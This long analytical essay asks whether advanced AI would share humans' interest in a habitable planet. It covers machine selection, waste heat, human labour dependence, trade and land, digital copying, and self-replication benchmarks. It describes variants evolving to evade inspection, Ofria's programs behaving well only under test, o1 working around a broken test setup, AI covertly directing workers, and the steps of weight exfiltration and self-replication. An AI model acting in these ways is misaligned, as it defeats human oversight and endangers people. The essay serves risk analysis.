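Suppose an AI that cares about people runs 10,000 mines. After a software update, one mine starts to under-report its pollution. The AI sees no reason to slow that mine down, so the mine produces more than the others, and the AI copies its settings to other mines because they seem to work well. Selection then produces dirty rivers even though nothing in the system wants them, much as selection among cells produces cancers that harm the body.

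Landry estimates that the process would destroy the whole ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, gives several reasons why it would be much faster than ordinary evolution. Factories can reproduce hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. Software copies itself almost perfectly, and new variants could use abilities that engineers had already built into the system. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's *No People as Pets*, reports his conclusion that all carbon-based life would end, so Landry would not expect even Lovelock's human exhibits to survive.

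Other researchers have worried about self-reproducing machines for similar reasons. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) predicts that artificial agents that evolve and reproduce by themselves would sometimes multiply like a plague and then compete with organic life, including humans. It concludes that there are compelling reasons not to build them.

Petillo treats the fifth step above as uncontroversial, because making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Ellen adds that silicon has to be heated above 1,400°C to melt, while computing works best in extreme cold. But people live near steelworks that contain metal at about 1,500°C, since only the furnace has to be that hot. Ellen also writes that hardware would both tolerate and need a much wider range of temperatures than we can stand. But tolerating a temperature is different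 from needing it, and a chip that can work at 100°C doesn't need the world to be that hot.

This criticism weakens the argument less than one might hope. A machine that can tolerate conditions that would kill us has no need to create them, but it also has no need to prevent them. If its industry gradually used up the oxygen, the machine would not suffer, so its own needs would give it no reason to stop. Petillo thinks people have some hope of not destroying their environment because they depend on it, and that AI would lack "this critical saving grace".

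Most critics focus on the claim about control, which Ellen agrees is the main point of dispute. One commenter on Ellen's post suggests that a single AI could run many copies that constantly compared their software and shut down any copy that had changed. Another, replying to Petillo, says people already run very complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and wide safety margins, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. Ellen replies that engineers know exactly what counts as an error in a string of bits, but nobody can list everything that would count as one in an automated economy. Ellen also argues that inspection makes matters worse in one respect, because the variants that survive are the ones inspectors can't detect.

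Suppose an unwanted variant would make two copies of itself between inspections, and inspectors catch 90% of them. Each variant then leaves 0.2 survivors on average, so its line soon dies out. Catching anything over half would be enough, so control can work even when it is far from complete. But if one rare kind of variant is so well hidden that inspectors catch only 40%, each leaves 1.2 survivors on average, and after 100 inspections a line that got going would have about 80 million members.

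Inspectors might well notice 80 million of something and learn to catch it. The outcome depends on whether they learn to find hidden variants faster than new kinds of hiding appear. Charles Ofria found that self-copying programs evolved to behave well only while he was testing them. This shows that staying ahead can be hard, but not that it is impossible, and Ofria was one person working with much simpler tools than a superintelligence would have. Ellen says that the full proof requires patience and a lot of unfamiliar reasoning. Petillo claims only to have shown that the argument is plausible, which seems about right.

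Critics have also pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth to us. Ellen answers that a population of machine parts can't decide to emigrate, any more than an invasive species in Australia can agree to move to another island. Some would leave, and the ones that stayed would take over the Earth. This is a good answer if nobody is in charge. But a single AI firmly in control could decide for all its parts, so the disagreement depends on whether any AI would have that control.

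The same is partly true of the suggestion that humans and machines might live in symbiosis. Ellen doubts that machines would gain enough from us to make the exchange worthwhile, and notes that the partners in past symbioses were all organic and so had similar needs. An AI that valued people could maintain the partnership even if it gained little, but only if it could keep its values. A commenter also proposes that an AI that cared about us could shut itself down if it found that Landry was right, since 500 years is plenty of time to notice. That seems reasonable, provided the AI noticed before its values changed and had no other reason to keep running.

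### Sunlight and waste heat

Even if the machines left, people might not be safe from what they did elsewhere. Yudkowsky argued this in 2024 against the view that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines them surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson shell). The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so they would give up almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. Yudkowsky expects that they would close the gap anyway if they didn't care about anything on Earth, for the same reason that a billionaire won't overpay for a cookie.

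The collectors would turn sunlight into useful work and then into waste heat, which they would have to radiate as infrared. If they were closer to the Sun than we are, the Earth might still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants can't use to grow. The Earth could then keep the moderate temperature that Lovelock says humans and machines both need, while every crop failed for lack of visible light.

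Yudkowsky argues that machines would try to collect all the sunlight because developers train AI systems to persist with hard problems. Systems that give up easily are less profitable. His example is an OpenAI model, o1, that was supposed to break into a computer during a test. The target failed to start because of a mistake in the test's set-up, so o1 found a way to start it and read off the secret it was meant to steal. This is some evidence that training produces persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would go on collecting energy forever, since o1 had a definite task and stopped when it was done.

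The argument from dependence is slightly stronger because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. In Mohseni's model, people who received so small a share would only have to add about one part in two billion to what the machines could produce. But they would have to add more than the machines could get from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if supporting humans were the best use of it. People would have much better prospects with an AI that cared about them even slightly. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, which is around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He agrees that an AI that wanted to keep us alive could easily spare that much, but disagrees with the optimists about whether anyone knows how to build such an AI.

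Waste heat would also be a problem if the machines stayed on Earth. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, so energy use would have to grow a hundredfold to match it. If a machine economy increased its energy use by 10% a year, this would take about 48 years. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than the energy they supplied, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Nuclear power or energy beamed from space would not have this offset, so all the energy supplied would be extra heat.

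After another 24 years at the same rate, energy use would be a thousand times what it is now, and the waste heat would match the warming effect of ten doublings of carbon dioxide. If each doubling still warmed the planet by about 3°C, the average temperature would reach 45°C. If Lovelock was right about the oceans, machines that planned to stay on Earth would have to stop increasing their energy use at about that temperature. The interest in a cool Earth that he thought machines share with people is therefore real, but it would limit the machines only many years after people had died of heat or hunger.

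### A need that everyone has and nobody pays for

A group of agents can all need something and still fail to provide it. The discussion so far has mostly treated the machines as acting together, as Lovelock did when he wrote about what "the cyborgs" would do.

Suppose ten agents all want a cooler planet, and any of them can pay 3 for an amount of cooling that is worth 1 to each of the ten. The total benefit of 10 is well above the price, but the agent that pays gets back only 1.

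| Number of others who pay | An agent's result if it pays | An agent's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Whatever the others do, each agent is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay. If they all reason this way, each gets 0 when it could have had 7. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because none of them has miscalculated. The problem doesn't arise in Daisyworld, because a white daisy cools itself more than it cools its neighbours. A country that cuts its emissions gets no such private benefit, because its carbon dioxide would have spread around the world.

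Climate policy is an example of this. In 1992, governments that all needed a habitable planet agreed that they should prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than they were then. Ignorance, lobbying and the usefulness of coal and oil explain part of this, but each country would also prefer the others to cut emissions first. People have warmed the climate even though they depend on it about as completely as any agent could.

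They did better with the ozone layer, partly thanks to Lovelock. In 1957 he had invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of chemicals in the air, and in the early 1970s he used it to show that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in fridges and spray cans, were building up in the atmosphere. Other scientists found that they destroyed ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover. Only a few companies made most of the gases, and they soon had substitutes to sell. The American government also estimated that the benefits to the United States alone would far exceed the cost.

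That is like giving one agent in the example a larger stake. If cooling was worth 4 to one of the ten, that agent would spend 3 on it without waiting for the others, who would benefit without contributing. A single AI that controlled most of the world's machines would be in this position, so it would be more likely than many competing AIs to look after any condition they all needed. However, people would find it much harder to bargain with.

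But the AI would pay for only as much cooling as it wanted for itself. If it was content with an average of 25°C, it would pay to keep the planet at that temperature and no cooler. Another ten degrees of cooling would be worth a great deal to people but very little to the AI, so people would have to pay for it themselves.

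## How long AI will need human labour

If people had to trade with an AI for extra cooling, or for anything else, they would need something to offer. At present they could offer their labour, because no AI system could keep running for long without it.

### What would stop working if everyone died

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died at once today, the things that keep AI running would fail one after another.

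| Where people work | What they do there | When an AI would miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | supply fuel, adjust output, deal with faults | within hours or days |
| Power lines and substations | repair storm damage, replace transformers | after the first bad storm |
| Data centres | replace failed parts, maintain the cooling | within weeks |
| Chip factories | adjust and repair the machines | as chips wore out, over five to seven years |
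| Mines and refineries | supply quartz, copper and chemicals | when stocks ran out |

The times are rough guesses, except for the lifetime of chips, which comes from AI Impacts.

Each of these places also depends on the others. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene hit Spruce Pine, North Carolina, whose mines supply most of the world's very pure quartz. Manufacturers need this quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon for chips. The mines stopped production until crews had restored power and cleared the roads with trucks, fuel and cable that other people had made.

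Chip factories would be especially hard to replace. AI Impacts points out that each step in making advanced chips involves only a few companies, scattered around the world, and that outsiders have struggled to copy what they do. Robots with excellent hands wouldn't solve this immediately, since most people have excellent hands and still couldn't run a chip factory without years of practice.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that it never looks at these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. This seems fair. An AI with no people to serve could manage with a small part of the world's electricity and hardware. If chips wore out only while they were running, and the AI ran a tenth of them at a time, a stock that would otherwise last six years would last 60. Solar panels often work for 25 years or more. But even this AI would need some reliable robots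 to install the spare chips and mend the panels before it could do without people, and it would have to build its own chip industry before the stock ran out.

### When AI could manage alone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. By her definition, the AIs must be able to keep multiplying indefinitely after all humans died. They would need to mine quartz, etch chips and build power stations themselves, and eventually to cope with shortages, pollution from their own factories, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

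This is a demanding standard. An AI that wanted only to carry on at its present size would need less.

An AI could also be intelligent enough to run every power station through robots and still depend on people because nobody had built the robots. Cotra accepts this consequence of her definition. She expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay most of this by more than a couple of years.

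In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three thresholds that an industry would pass as AI took it over. At adequacy, AI and machines can produce something without people, however little. No major industry has reached this point. If every farm worker stopped work, for example, the tractors would stop and output would fall to zero. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, because they would contribute less than it takes to deal with them and feed them. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person helping a chess computer can only slow it down or make it play worse.

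Some made-up figures for a chip industry show how the thresholds differ. People who lose the AI in this example keep their ordinary machines.

| Stage | Output with both | Output without AI | Output without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 70 | 2 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 5 | 101 |

An AI that killed everyone at adequacy would survive but lose 98% of its output. At parity it would still lose more than half. People therefore keep some protection after they stop being indispensable, because killing them would still greatly reduce the AI's output. A patient AI might accept that loss, though. If it could double its remaining 2 units of output every year, it would be producing more than 100 again within six years.

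Cotra thinks AI research will pass these thresholds before AI production does. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. By then, she thinks, AIs would need so little practice to learn a new skill that taking over mines and factories would mostly require building enough robots. Adequacy in production is roughly the same as self-sufficient AI. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

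### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

Much of Lee's pessimism comes from having been too optimistic before. Six years earlier he had visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that they needed too much human maintenance for a business with thin margins. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago,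 and it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

Delivering lunch is a poor comparison in one respect, because there is little money in it. Cotra expects AI companies to want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can produce. Anyone who could build and run chip factories without scarce experts would make a fortune. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he doubts that robots would help much. He supposes that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work and that the remaining workers are there for when machines break.

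Lee and Cotra also disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee thinks the robots' hands are far behind human hands, which are full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg with just enough force to hold it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which she took to argue that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they don't yet have sensors that record what human hands feel. She also mentioned a common reply, that robot hands might use extra sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for imperfect cameras. Cotra thinks the robots' software is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, better software could suddenly make existing robots much more useful.

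Dexterity may matter less than it seems to. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could probably do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee is more worried about reliability. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would be useless to most businesses. He expects that once engineers have a good prototype, they will need another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

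Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs while the experts are still around, because automating them is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second answer depends on how much time the AI has. An AI that had made its chips last 60 years would have time for many errors, but one that needed new chips within six would be taking a serious risk.

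Lee's strongest point may be that self-sufficiency requires AI to do every necessary job. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a task and hire someone for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. Suppose the AI supply chain involves 1,000 kinds of job, and machines have a 99.9% chance of being able to do each one. If these chances were independent, the probability that machines could do all 1,000 would be only 37%. Cotra would say they aren't independent, because she expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at about the same time, as language models learned to write essays and computer code together. A robot that could do the first 990 jobs could probably do the other ten.

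Both sets of odds are personal judgements, and the debate includes no calculation of either. Lee's examples come from years when human engineers did nearly all the work, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does much of it. Cotra's forecast depends on a large increase in AI's general intelligence. She also allows that AI might skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop, and there is little evidence either way.

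### Counting robots

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what would change their minds. Both want to see how many humanoid robots companies make and how quickly the robots improve. Lee considers humanoids an early warning sign, because a company that needs only specialised robots probably still has people doing the rest of the work.

Counts of humanoid robots vary a lot. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports the International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 for 2025, which excludes consumer and military models. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids of all kinds that year. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000,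 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

Growth has continued since then. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids during the year. Both figures could be right only if the last quarter was far larger than the earlier ones or China counts robots that Counterpoint doesn't.

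The number of these robots is rising about as fast as Cotra could hope, but few of them do work that an AI would need done, such as keeping a power station running. Research institutions bought many of the ones sold in 2025, and carmakers were trying them out singly or in tens. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, and Counterpoint still describes their use in factories and warehouses as proof of concept.

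Factories use far more ordinary robots, such as mechanical arms bolted to the floor. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the total at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate the number would double about every eight years. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 more in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). This steady growth is much too slow for machines to run the whole economy within ten years.

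Production could speed up if robots became much more useful. Denain and Rivière consider a case in which humanoids can do most manual work by the end of 2027 and demand suddenly becomes enormous. Manufacturers would need six to nine months to build a factory in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. They would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. Current production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to humanoids. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

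The number of robots this would put to work depends on how long each one lasts. If manufacturers made 5 million a year and each worked for ten years, there would eventually be 50 million at work. If each lasted one year, there would never be more than 5 million, and if each lasted a week, fewer than 100,000. Lee is therefore right to care about repair as much as production.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, drops both assumptions. Forethought expects three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally very small machines build almost anything.

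Forethought estimates that the first stage would bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Constant expert advice might double what each worker produces, and better-run firms might triple output. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If those goods were all buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks clever AI management could make this doubling two to four times faster. The other method starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people each earning $40,000 a year, partly because it doesn't sleep.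 It would earn back its cost in five months. But someone would also have to build the new factories, and doing so quickly is expensive, so Forethought again arrives at about a year.

Growth should then accelerate, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. In many industries the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before costs halved and the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the world started with a million robots, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three only three months each. The world would have a billion robots in a little over five years, compared with ten years at a constant rate. For the final stage, Forethought points to rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do it in days. Engineers may not be able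 to build a machine that multiplies that fast, even though some animals with brains do.

These estimates start from the moment when machines can do all physical work, so they don't help much in predicting when that will happen. They also assume that nothing in the chain is unusually hard to expand. Forethought admits that if one kind of factory or machine were slow to improve and had no substitute, it would hold back everything else. At one point Forethought also gives a slower estimate, that the number of robots would probably take a few years to double at first. But if the estimates are roughly right, the period when AI needs many people could end quite quickly once robots are good enough.

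### Controlling the workers it needs

Until then, an AI that needed workers could still rule them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that an AI would need robots that worked without human help if it wanted to run a world without people, but that it could control the world without any robots by keeping people under its command. Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work.

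In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people can. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Earpieces would weaken the workers' position even if everyone wore them voluntarily. A chip engineer can ask for a high salary today because few other people know how to fix a particular machine. If an AI knew how to fix it and only needed someone to follow its instructions, almost anyone could take the engineer's place. The AI would still depend on human workers as a group, but no longer depend much on any one of them.

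AI might also need fewer workers. Forethought estimates that each worker's output rises about sixfold when AI directs both the worker and the firm. Cotra guesses that today's AI relies on the work of tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million, a sixfold gain would cut it to 5 million. But if the AI industry grew sixfold in the meantime, it would need as many people as before, and manual workers might be well paid for a while because AI had made them so productive. Whether they kept those gains would depend on whether they could leave, as it did for peasants after the Black Death.

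AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it hard to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills, because they are spread across so many countries. But most of them would not need to be persuaded to do anything unusual. A miner in Chile already digs copper without knowing whose machines it will end up in. If an AI controlled the companies at the end of the supply chain, it could pay the miner an ordinary wage, and the miner might never find out that an AI was involved. Cotra mentions that an AI might secretly manipulate people into building the industry that would later replace them.

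People would have power over an AI if they knew what was happening and acted together. An AI needs electricity all the time, whereas people can live without it, so a general strike at power stations could shut an AI down. Such a strike would be hard to carry out, because modern cities need electricity to pump water and keep food cold, and many people would die in a long blackout. The AI could also prepare for a blackout by storing fuel or building its own power supply.

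This power would shrink along with the number of workers. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, work out how many people it could lose without affecting AI, and track that number over time. A million workers would struggle to keep a plan secret, and a fair number would probably refuse to help with something terrible. If the AI needed only a few hundred, it could choose willing people or frighten others into helping.

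Depending on workers also gives an AI a reason to replace them. Uber relied on human drivers but spent years and a lot of money trying to develop cars that did not need them. The drivers kept working because they needed the money, and their fares helped pay for the research. An AI that depended on people might not have to start such a project. Companies are already trying to automate mines, warehouses and chip factories for commercial reasons, so the AI could wait for them to succeed or help them.

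### Why trade might not protect people

Even if people were no longer indispensable, comparative advantage might still give AI a reason to trade with them.

David Ricardo gave the classic example in 1817. England needs 100 workers for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it is better at both. If each country makes its own, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, England uses 200 workers and Portugal 160. They have as much cloth and wine as before, and both have workers to spare.

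If AI takes Portugal's place and people take England's, the example seems to guarantee people jobs permanently. They would do whatever they were least bad at, while AI spent its time on something more valuable.

But Ricardo noticed that his example only works if workers and capital stay in their own country. If they could move freely, he wrote, making both the cloth and the wine in Portugal would benefit English investors and the consumers of both countries. People and machines share one planet, so an AI could use land and energy where they are, by taking them from the people who use them now.

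Suppose a person can make goods worth 2 a day, using land and energy that machines could use to make goods worth 5. The person owns the land and would work for a wage of 1.5.

| What the AI does | What the AI gets | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person idle | 0 | 0 |
| Hires the person | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rents the land and energy for 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Takes the land and energy | 5, less the cost of taking them | 0 |

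Hiring the person is better for both sides than leaving them idle, as the principle of comparative advantage predicts. But if taking the land costs nothing, the AI gets ten times as much by taking it as by hiring the person. Even if machines could make only 1 on the land, half of what the person makes, the AI would still get more by taking it than the 0.5 it gets by hiring them.

Something other than the gains from trade therefore has to stop the AI from taking the land. The AI might care about the person, or the person might have allies who could inflict enough losses to deter it. A court might also punish the AI, which is why some proposals for living with AI rely on property rights. If hiring were the AI's only alternative, it would take expected losses of more than 4.5 a day to deter it, but losses of more than 3 would be enough if it could rent the land for 3. Being able to sell or rent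 property to machines therefore makes people somewhat safer, as well as richer.

But the rent goes to people who own something that machines need. Someone with no land would have only their labour to sell, and would have to buy food from farmers who could rent their fields to machines instead. The farmers would charge enough to make up for the lost rent. If growing a day's food took land and energy that could be rented to machines for 3, a worker who made goods worth 2 a day couldn't afford to eat. Comparative advantage implies that this worker could still find paid work, but not that they could live on the wage.

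An AI would have less reason to compete with people for land while there were still empty deserts to build in. It could leave farms alone and lose almost nothing, and might well prefer trade to a fight. This could keep people safe for a long time if machine industry grew as slowly as the number of factory robots does now. But if it doubled every year, as Forethought thinks possible, machines that covered 1% of the usable land would cover all of it in less than seven years.

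## Limits on reproduction, and agents that can be copied

No group of people could multiply that fast by having children. A population growing 3.5% a year, close to the fastest that births have ever made a country grow, doubles in about 20 years. At that rate, a thousand enhanced humans would need about 200 years to become a million. Slow reproduction restrains a capable person in several ways, but only some give that person a stake in how other people fare.

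Needing a partner to reproduce creates a common interest, though perhaps with few people. The Habsburg kings of Spain kept marrying their cousins and nieces to keep power in the family. The last of them, Charles II, was about as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He married twice but had no children, and his line ended in 1700. A ruling family that wants healthy descendants therefore needs reasonably healthy outsiders to marry. But a few thousand outsiders would probably be enough, and they wouldn't have to be free, since conquerors have often taken wives by force.

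Children also differ from their parents, and this may be the closest reproduction comes to giving a powerful person the same interests as everyone else. If a woman's intelligence is seven standard deviations above average for purely genetic reasons, and she and her descendants all have children with average partners, her advantage will roughly halve in each generation. Her children will be about 3.5 standard deviations above average, her grandchildren 1.75 and her great-grandchildren 0.9, a level that nearly one person in five reaches. If she cares about her great-grandchildren, she has a reason to want a society that treats fairly ordinary people well. However, she may not care about them, or the family may pay for enhancement again in every generation.

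Children can also disagree with their parents. Stalin's daughter Svetlana defected to the United States in 1967 and denounced his regime. A dictator who can't rely on his children has less power over the future, but this doesn't make him treat people any better while he rules.

People who can't make copies of themselves need others to do the work, so a tyrant, like a state, has an interest in keeping some workers and soldiers alive. AI and robots could end that need, even though the tyrant would still reproduce as slowly as before.

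The long wait for enhanced children to grow up limits power without changing the children's interests. It would give other people about two decades to find out what the children were like and change the programme, whereas nobody would have time to respond if the children grew up in a week.

### Copies and chips

A digital agent can multiply without a partner, and its copies start out identical to it and ready to work. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people take nine months to produce "a drooling baby", while software is easy to reproduce quickly and exactly, "provided computer hardware is available".

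An AI model can be copied quickly, but the number of chips available limits how many copies can run at once. If a model filled a terabyte, a connection that carried ten gigabits a second could send it to another data centre in about 13 minutes. If each running copy needs ten chips, an agent with a million chips can run 100,000 copies. It could store many more, but it would need more chips to run them.

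Those 100,000 copies could do more than the same number of people. They wouldn't need sleep or weekends, so they could work as many hours as 420,000 people on 40-hour weeks. Shulman and Bostrom also think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. The agent might therefore prefer 10,000 copies running ten times as fast, especially for work where each step depends on the last.

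The number of copies can grow if manufacturers make more chips or engineers find a way to run each copy on fewer. Halving the chips each copy needs would double the number of copies that the same chips could run. If efficiency stayed the same and the stock of chips grew by 30% a year, there would be 190 times as many copies after 20 years, while a human population growing by 3.5% a year would only have doubled.

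Rapid copying could hurt people even if no AI wanted to harm them. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does work that pays a person $20 an hour. Companies will keep adding copies, and competition will push the price of that work down towards $1. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people may not be able to live on such wages. English wages stayed high for more than a century after the Black Death partly because people take so long to replace. If landlords could have copied the surviving labourers, those labourers would have gained very little from the shortage of workers.

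Copying also removes a protection that people have against human tyrants, who have only one body and eventually die. If the police shut down one copy of a digital agent, the others keep running, and any of them can restart the lost one from a stored file.

### Mortal computation

Some kinds of computer would make AI much harder to copy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, distinguishes two kinds of computation.

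A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Digital chips handle these numbers so precisely that the same weights produce practically the same behaviour on any suitable machine. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a digital model immortal because it can outlast any machine it runs on. But digital computers use a lot of energy and are hard to make.

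An analogue device does arithmetic directly with physical quantities such as voltages. It can use very little power, but no two devices are quite alike. One component might multiply a signal by 1.9 and its counterpart in the next device by 2.1. A network can learn to compensate for these differences, but *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this ties it to the device on which it learned. Settings that compensate for the 1.9 would give wrong answers on the other device. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware stops working.

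Human brains are mortal in this sense, so people need schools to pass on what they know. An old analogue computer could pass on its knowledge only if a younger one learned to imitate its answers, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Thousands of identical digital models can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different subject, by evening they could all know something about every subject.

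*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general intelligence may need mortal computation. If so, a capable AI would share some human limits. It couldn't escape by copying itself elsewhere, so the police could stop it by seizing one machine. Its successors would need teaching, and they would all turn out slightly different.

But a factory could make thousands of blank devices a day, and one teacher could train them all at once. The AI wouldn't need human partners or breathable air, so being mortal would limit its power without giving it any interest in keeping people alive. It might even have more reason to fight anyone who tried to switch it off and dismantle it, because it would have no backup.

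Powerful AI will probably stay digital for now. Hinton notes that backpropagation, the usual way to train digital networks, works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analogue hardware. Digital models have also become far more capable since 2023, which makes it less likely that general intelligence requires other hardware. A company with millions of customers would lose a great deal if it had to train each analogue device separately.

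Hinton sees one advantage in digital intelligences. He expects them to be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and didn't evolve. They might also lack any desire for offspring. Evolution favoured ancestors who were inclined to have children, whereas an AI might have only instrumental reasons to copy itself. But those reasons could be strong, since an agent can pursue almost any goal better with a large workforce that shares it. Hinton thinks we probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

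### What tests of self-replication have found

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems could copy themselves without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) uses 20 evaluations to test four abilities an AI would need: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running without people regaining control of it.

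The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. However, the score was the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time would score 52% if attempts are independent. The models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but they all failed an identity check like the ones banks use. They also had trouble keeping copies running and getting past realistic protections for a model's weights.

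Scores have risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models were above 60%. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. If the chances were independent, a model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four 13% of the time, and a model with a 90% chance at each would do so 66% of the time. Steady progress on the separate steps could therefore produce a fairly sudden jump in the ability to complete all of them.

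*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, gave more attention to whether copies last, counting a model as replicating only if its copies could persist and work in different computing environments. It found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty in keeping track of context and making decisions with other agents.

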